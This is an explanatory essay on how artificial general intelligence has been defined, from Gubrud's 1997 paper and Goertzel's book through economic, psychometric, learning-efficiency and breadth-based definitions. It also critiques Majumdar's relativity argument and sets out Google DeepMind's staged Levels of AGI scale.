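# How artificial general intelligence is defined, and how staged scales of progress become outdated

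## What is AGI supposed to mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as planning a trip or proving a theorem, at about the human level or above. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition in its overview *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", but warns that definitions vary. Researchers disagree about how many tasks are enough and which people to compare the system with. Several organisations have therefore replaced the single threshold with a staged scale, an ordered series of levels for tracking progress towards AGI and on to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans across many domains.

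### Narrow and general AI

Most AI before the 2020s was narrow. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. A narrow chess program may beat every living player and still be unable to play draughts.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality, or how many tasks it can do. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate yet general (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Scientific American, September 2026). A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text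 to predict the next word. This is a single task, but doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. The resulting program will attempt almost anything a user can put into words, though it may do most of it badly.

Whether someone thinks AGI already exists can depend on how much weight they give each dimension. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were AGI because generality was what mattered. Looking at the same models, Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough across its range to qualify. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a similar dispute followed a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, and the parties largely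 agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

### Gubrud's paper and Goertzel's book

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. Most of the paper is about the danger of arms races. Gubrud warns that factories that copy themselves could produce weapons so fast that rival states would feel pressed to strike first, and near the end presents AI as another route to the same danger. Under Gubrud's definition, a system must equal or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

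The setting explains the wording. Gubrud thought people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. He therefore cared whether a machine could replace them in running a mine or planning a battle, not whether it was conscious or resembled a brain inside. Morris and colleagues object that "complexity and speed" describes how a machine works rather than what it can do, and that modern language models perform well without learning as humans do. Their objection is fair to the first clause but less so to the whole definition, which depends on whether machines can replace people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read like a neutral remark about work in general.

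Gubrud also saw a problem that later definitions also face. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote, because a machine that reasoned like a person would also work without breaks, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. He predicted that real systems would take unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. If he is right, there may never be a time when a machine's abilities all equal a person's, which makes "human level" an awkward endpoint.

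Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. The term spread through a book that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing with Cassio Pennachin in the early 2000s. They wanted chapters from people who still aimed to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too provocative, since narrow AI is also real, and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", unaware of Gubrud's paper. Sources differ slightly on the date. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* puts it at "2002 or so" and TIME also gives 2002, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, Gubrud appeared in an online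 discussion around 2005 to point out that he had used the term first.

Goertzel had doubts about each word of "artificial general intelligence". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, but that term implied that every existing system was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether computers can really have minds.

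### What the early definitions took for granted

The book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) contains at least two accounts of its subject. The opening chapter describes an AGI as a program that solves complex problems in different domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The other account, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Both differ from Gubrud's definition, which a machine could meet without any inner life. The opening chapter's wording would exclude such a machine, however much work it did.

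Neither account requires an AGI to match a human score. The chapter does list abilities an AGI should have to be roughly like human intelligence, including learning from teachers and getting better at new kinds of problem with experience. Pennachin and Goertzel worried that the list might be too closely based on humans. They pointed out that human intelligence "is not all that general", because much of it serves vision, movement and social life, and people handle many other problems only slowly, with the help of tools such as mathematics.

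Morris and colleagues report Legg's own, plainer definition as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It leaves out physical work, so a system doesn't need a robot body to qualify. It doesn't require an inner life either. It also introduces the comparison with ordinary people that most later definitions share. Morris and colleagues ask which tasks and which people it refers to.

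Legg also worked with Hutter on a more abstract definition. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes it from their 2007 work: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts to reach a goal. The definition doesn't mention people. It treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for general intelligence, so anyone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived has to find a threshold elsewhere.

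The small community that formed around the book accepted all this. Goertzel described its beginnings in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013). A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to a yearly conference that started in Memphis in 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel realised how many researchers had been working towards general AI without discussing it openly, for fear of their reputations. He and Pennachin had written that colleagues treated the subject rather like perpetual motion. He openly said that one of his main aims had been to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He also wanted the conferences to be neutral between methods, so that logicians and brain modellers could meet under one name. In their introduction to a later collection of papers, Wang and Goertzel counted the precise definition of AGI as "part of the subject matter" of the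 field.

That is a reasonable attitude for a research community, where leaving the central question open does no harm and may help. It suits a company's mission less well. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to develop AGI, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it in terms of economically valuable work. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that by September 2026 many people who said "AGI" meant superintelligence, or were asking whether a machine was conscious.

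### From a phrase to a measurement

An operational definition specifies the measurement that decides whether a term applies. None of the early definitions of AGI does this. Making them operational requires a series of choices, and each can change whether a system counts as AGI.

The usual instrument is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score means little without a human baseline, which specifies the people the system is compared with and the conditions under which they take the test. In one Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. In another, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the baseline for a test of English writing leaves out people who cannot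 read or speak English fluently. Because most adults cannot program, a system that writes simple scripts would easily beat the typical member of a representative sample, but it might rank near the bottom among working programmers.

A test for AGI could assess either a language model alone or the whole system built around it. In current usage, an AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing the web or running code, instead of only replying to a question. To do this, a language model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because developers often do not disclose its parts and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent, much as a calculator would make a person seem cleverer.

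The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can greatly change the model's score. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent is put into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and must work out the goal. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, so if a definition of AGI required 90% on this benchmark without specifying the harness, it would be unclear whether the model qualified.

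Even with an agreed baseline and harness, evaluators must still decide how to combine the results. AI systems tend to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and these strengths and weaknesses change over time. When Morris and colleagues assessed the leading language models in September 2023, they named mathematics as a weak point. Three years later, Huxiu ranked mathematics first among the strengths of frontier models, ahead of factual memory, and listed learning from new experience and reading social situations as weaknesses. An average can hide a gap that would make a system useless for a particular job, while a rule that allows no gaps would fail a system for one persistent weakness, however well it did on everything else.

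### What people want a definition for

The right choices depend on what the definition is for. Morris and colleagues say people use the concept of AGI as a goal for research, as the subject of predictions, and as a marker for the point at which extreme risks begin. Contracts and laws also use it to trigger changes in somebody's rights or duties.

The goal is the oldest of these, and Morris and colleagues trace it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field of AI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes it. A goal can be vague and still inspire people, but a forecast has to be specific enough for someone to decide whether it came true. The dates in Legg's forecasts depend on which definition of AGI he uses. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, reports that by "minimal AGI" he means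 an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

The best-known contractual trigger was in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Huxiu, Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the contract did not clearly define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a financial test of around $100 billion in profits. A revision in April 2026 replaced the triggers with fixed dates.

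The profit test had an advantage in a contract because accountants can count profits and a court can check the accounts, while no one could do the same for "the cognitive tasks people can typically do". It gives almost no guidance as a research goal, since a researcher cannot work out from a sum of money what the system should be able to do, and a company might earn the sum from advertising. A forecaster who adopted it would have to predict prices, competition and regulation as well as the technology. Morris and colleagues make a similar complaint about economic definitions in general, since a system may be capable of valuable work that legal or social obstacles keep it from doing.

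The profit test is even less useful as a warning of danger. METR counts help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks of AGI, and adds that systems short of AGI could cause lesser forms of these harms. Such harms could occur long before the profits. If a company judged a model too dangerous to sell and kept it in the laboratory, the model would earn nothing, so the test would never give a warning.

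## What do the main definitions measure?

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they count as an achievement. Two definitions may both use the term "human-level" while one counts finished tasks and the other counts how quickly a system learned to do them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions by this unit of achievement. A similar sorting gives five families: performance on the cognitive tasks people do, economic output, a profile of scores on psychological tests, efficiency in learning new skills, and breadth alone.

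Whether a system counts as AGI can depend entirely on what the definition measures. The same paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but not under the psychometric or learning-based definitions. It couldn't be judged under the economic definition because nobody had the necessary data on AI replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

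### Performance on cognitive tasks

Some definitions compare the range of a machine's abilities with that of humans. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Goertzel aims for broad ability at the human level and beyond. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This is a much higher standard than Legg's, despite the similar wording. Typical people can follow a recipe and read a bus timetable, but Hassabis's definition also covers proving theorems, interpreting Finnish in court and diagnosing rare diseases, and no single person can do all of that.

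The case for comparing machines with people is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. The comparison helps define "general" without requiring a theory of intelligence, and it lets engineers build the machine however they like.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they hold that human intelligence is specialised, and they add that people don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good only compared with other humans, who play chess badly, and that a programmer with a modern computer can beat him without much effort. If humans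 are not general, a definition that uses them as the model of generality contradicts itself.

Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, given enough time and memory, a brain could learn anything computable, just as a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can carry out any computation. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

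They are probably right about brains, but this weakens the definition only slightly. A test of whether a machine can do what people do gives the same result whether or not the human range of abilities is general. The objection is stronger against the assumption that a machine with that range could do everything worth doing. Goertzel does not assume this, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

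### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Goldfeder and colleagues quote an earlier version of this idea from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid.

Paid work is an attractive measure because employers already judge it and pay for useful results, regardless of a system's benchmark scores. It also includes skills that a test designer might overlook, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

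The word "most" in the charter's definition could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. The definition, unlike Legg's, also includes physical work. A system that did all office work but no nursing, building or cleaning might do more than half of all work measured by wages but less than half measured by hours.

What counts as valuable work also changes as machines improve. Before electronic computers, firms and governments paid people to do arithmetic. Machines now do it for almost nothing, and nobody would list it as valuable human work. If AI made translation nearly free, translation too would shrink as a share of the economy, and the remaining valuable work would increasingly be work that AI could not yet do. Measuring against the jobs and wages of a fixed year would solve this, but the charter doesn't specify a year.

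An evaluator could assess a system against the charter's definition by testing it on a sample of tasks from a sample of occupations, just as a statistical office estimates unemployment without interviewing every household. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they object that nobody can assess the definition because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. But a sample of tasks would still leave out much of a job, such as dealing with colleagues or being responsible for a project over months.

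In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Hassabis, proposed a more compact economic test, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. To succeed honestly, it would need to research a market, make a plan, deal with suppliers and recover from mistakes, and the result is a single number. Suleyman presented this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage short of AGI.

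However, a single success would be weak evidence, because a system that staked all the money on one fair bet with a tenfold payout would pass one time in ten. Repeating the test many times would make luck an unlikely explanation, but a narrow trading program or a system that committed fraud might still pass.

### A psychometric profile

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reject money as a measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and propose testing for it with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. The 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test.

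That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) after three psychologists, classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises McGrew's version, which has three layers. The top layer is a single general factor, called *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. The middle layer has 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory, and the bottom layer has more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nearly all the major intelligence tests given to individuals have followed CHC theory since around 2000.

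"A Definition of AGI" leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and movement because it is meant to measure only the mind. It groups the remaining abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
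| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
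| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into smaller abilities, each worth a set number of points. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting fixed questions. Anyone can judge whether a system can do the tasks, with the help of the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exam, but it also means two graders can give the same system different totals.

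GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The sample questions for that domain include summarising the end of a novel draft that the user had shared the day before. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding invented facts and for visual reasoning, such as recognising a shape after rotation. It scored zero for adaptation too, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile jagged because the same model got full marks in mathematics.

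In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their results can't show how close later models came to 100%. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do by December 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI on this test, though the results include no score for a human. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of a person's intelligence.

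Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but uses five domains, one of them sensory and motor, and scores each 0, 0.5 or 1. Small changes to the domains need not affect the results much. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term storage and retrieval, one of the 16 broad abilities, into two domains. If they had kept it whole and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61% and GPT-4 about 28%.

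How the scores are combined matters far more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and argues for giving the weakest domains more influence on the total. In an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, although GPT-5 did better in seven of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each domain as well as the total, since a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be badly impaired in practice.

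Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Developers give a model very long inputs so that it can reread a whole project instead of remembering it, or connect it to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. The group holds these workarounds against a model, even though people also keep notes and look things up, because they argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. That argument is based on the engineering of 2025, and better software could weaken it.

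### Efficiency in learning new skills

A score on a psychometric test may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that a machine's skill doesn't imply this general ability, because a machine can reach the same skill in a different way. He concludes that skill at a known task never demonstrates intelligence by itself.

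According to Chollet, developers can raise a program's skill in two ways. They can build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, or they can add training data. He illustrates the second with a large lookup table that stores the right move for each situation in the training data. In a new situation, the program plays the move stored for the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could do well at any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited examples. Its scores would rise as the table grew, but its ability to handle anything really new would stay the same.

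His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His measure controls for priors (what the system knew before it started), experience (the data or practice it used), and generalisation difficulty (how far the test situations differ from anything the system or its developers had prepared for). Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill,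 but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

All this is hard to measure exactly, and the benchmarks built on Chollet's work simplify it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the benchmark of that name, reduces efficiency to the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark when it needs no more moves than people do, on average across a private set of environments. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scores 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scores 0.18%. By September 2026, according to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

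Counting moves leaves out a model's experience from training, which is part of what Chollet wanted to control for. A model may have trained on millions of similar games, and private test environments reduce this problem without removing it. The count also leaves out the price of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the ARC benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

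Not everyone accepts that intelligence is efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. A practical objection is that a company can train a model once, however inefficiently, and then run as many copies as it can afford, whereas a person's skill dies with the person. If the model can design a drug or break into a power grid, people have to deal with that ability no matter how much data went into training it.

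Chollet partly answers this in his paper. He accepts that performance is the right measure when the goal is a particular task, and wants his own measure used for systems that must handle situations their makers did not plan for. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds a stricter version of the view. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. A system could take over much human work without meeting that standard.

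### Breadth alone

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set the lowest bar of the five. They counted the language models of 2023 as AGI because the models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities.

People can reason without language. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models. The models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

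The view's main merit is that it reflects a real break in the history of AI. Developers once had to build a new program for each kind of problem, whereas users can ask a language model for almost anything. A definition that requires expert performance in every field does not mark that change.

But breadth needs some minimum of competence. A program that answered every question with nonsense would attempt as many tasks as any language model, and nobody would call it general. Agüera y Arcas treats the level of intelligence as a separate dimension, as one might say that a struggling pupil has general intelligence but uses it badly. That is a fair answer to complaints about mediocre work, but it doesn't establish how good an attempt must be to count as doing the task. Anyone who sets that minimum is comparing performance again, with a lower threshold. On this definition the question was also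 settled in 2023, so it can't help anyone judge what has happened since.

### The settings each definition leaves open

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" as a definition with hidden parameters. The phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. The table checks the five families of definitions for similar gaps, with two rows for the economic family.

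| Definition | Which people | Which tasks, and how many | Tools | Reliability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks (Legg) | Typical people | Cognitive tasks, with no list or required share | Open | Open |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | "Humans", at no stated level | "Most" valuable work, with no unit for counting it | Open | Open |
| Economic test (Suleyman) | None | One long project | Open | Starting capital fixed, number of attempts open |
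| Psychometric profile | A well-educated adult with mastery of every area | Ten domains, with full marks in all | Workarounds suspect | Grader judges reliability; speed counts, price does not |
| Learning efficiency, as in ARC-AGI-3 | A human baseline for the number of moves | New environments, averaged | Depends on the harness | Moves count, price does not |
| Breadth alone | None | Whatever users can put into words | Other programs allowed | Open |

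Reliability is easy to overlook, but it can change the verdict on whether a system meets a definition. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it cannot correct them. Such a system would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. One evaluator could truthfully report that it can do the job because it has done it, while another could truthfully report that it can't because no employer would accept the failure rate. Cost can also change the verdict. A system that matched a human bookkeeper on a test of cognitive tasks would still be useless as a replacement if it needed $10,000 of computing for an hour's bookkeeping.

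### Is generality always relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar turns these open settings into a mathematical argument. Majumdar claims that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker names the settings, and writes the property as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, the distribution μ gives the probability of each task, Π is the rule for scoring performance, and B is the budget of computing, memory, time and tools.

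To qualify, a system must satisfy nine conditions, including learning within a task, transfer of experience to new tasks and resistance to small changes. The condition for breadth is

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from μ.

The system must reach the pass mark θ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest failure rate the definition allows.

Majumdar's central theorem states that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, puts each in its own distribution, and sets the pass marks between the two levels of performance. This is an odd way to show something about generality, since a single task does not test it. The proof is also incomplete. Transfer, for instance, requires that earlier practice improve later performance, and the choice of pass marks does not ensure that.

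Whether a system meets a definition can depend on how many of the tested tasks are physical. For example, a definition might require 90% success overall, and a system might succeed at 95% of tasks on a computer but 20% of physical ones. If physical tasks make up 1% of the test, the system succeeds at about 94% and passes. If they make up 10%, it succeeds at 87.5% and fails. Legg's definition and OpenAI's charter differ in how much weight they give physical tasks, so a system could meet one and not the other even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

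Chollet had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 through the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no method is universally better. Goldfeder and colleagues use this result to argue that true generality is unattainable. But the theorem's average weights every conceivable problem equally, and Chollet notes that the problems that matter in our universe are not distributed that way. A system could therefore do badly on most conceivable problems and still do well on nearly all the ones anyone will ever care about.

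Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but would die on the surface of Venus, so human fitness is general only relative to a range of environments. Doctors and coaches still use the concept of fitness because everyone understands which range they mean. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three and almost unable to solve them in four.

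Even though a claim of AGI is relative to a distribution of tasks, some distributions are more sensible than others. Majumdar allows the claim to name a limited class of distributions instead of a single one, and a definition could require a system to pass under every reasonable mix of human tasks. But no definition can usefully require good performance under all distributions. Majumdar proves that the lowest average score across all of them equals the score on the system's worst task, so a system would fail if it were hopeless at even one task. Every human would fail for the same reason.

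Majumdar's proof doesn't support the paper's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof adds a task that the system fails and gives it a share η of the distribution, but it works only when η is larger than δ, the tolerated failure rate. If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks, the added task must make up more than 10% of the distribution. With the same tolerance, the proof's definition of distance implies that a system that currently fails on 2% of tasks will still meet the breadth condition after any shift of up to 8 percentage points. Arbitrarily small changes can disqualify only a system that barely passed.

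The theorem on robustness contains a plain error. The robustness condition permits a marked drop in performance on up to a fraction δ of tasks, but Majumdar claims that a drop on any fraction above zero violates it. The last step of the proof requires 1 to be no greater than 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is zero. If δ is 10%, for example, a marked drop on 1% of tasks still satisfies the condition.

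Majumdar's last major result is that no computer program can certify AGI without error. It relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether their behaviour has a given property (unless all of them have it or none do). Majumdar concludes that an AI system cannot reliably certify itself or an improved successor as AGI. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas the systems in the paper must stop when their budget runs out. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could therefore test a system on every one.

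Certification in practice also does not require certainty about every possible program. If a system succeeds at all of 300 tasks drawn at random, an examiner can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. But Majumdar is right that the examiner needs a distribution to draw the tasks from.

The paper also calls predicted dates for AGI "category errors". That is fair for a forecast of "AGI by 2030" with no further detail, but not for a forecast that some system will score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by 2030. That test specifies the domains and their weights, though graders might disagree over the last few points.

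## How do Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI work, and how have they aged?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is a staged scale that rates an AI system by how well it performs compared with people and by whether its abilities are narrow or general. Morris and colleagues published it in November 2023 and revised it in June 2024. Majumdar wants people to state certain settings whenever they make a claim about AGI. The scale specifies some of these, including the scores a system has to reach, but not the tasks, so two careful evaluators could still put the same system at different levels.

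### The six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, and drew from them six principles that any definition should follow:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A machine doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. It should also require metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or noticing when to ask for help.
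4. It should count what a system has shown it can do, even if nobody has put it to work.
5. The tasks should resemble ones that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
6. It should describe a path with several levels, not a single endpoint.

The first principle matches Alan Turing's approach. In 1950, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a person tries to tell a machine's written answers from a human's. But Morris and colleagues reject the game as a test for AGI. They point out that it often shows how easily people are fooled, and that language models had passed some versions of it by 2023.

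Counting a system's potential can conflict with testing it realistically. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. Its level therefore depends on the user's skill. The Expert estimate also departs from the scale's own rule, which requires a program at that level to draw better than 90% of people who can draw, not just better than most people.

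### Performance and generality

The scale is a matrix with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, who call the placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
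| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

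A system at the 90th percentile does better than about 90% of the people in the comparison. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 overall. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the paper, Morris (2024) goes slightly further and credits the same kind of models with "Competent or even Expert" performance on some narrow tasks.

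Older definitions of AGI can also fit into the levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI, because the chatbots of 2023 already met it. They think Competent AGI best matches many of the others, including Legg's definition and Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that "outperform humans" at most valuable work, at Virtuoso AGI.

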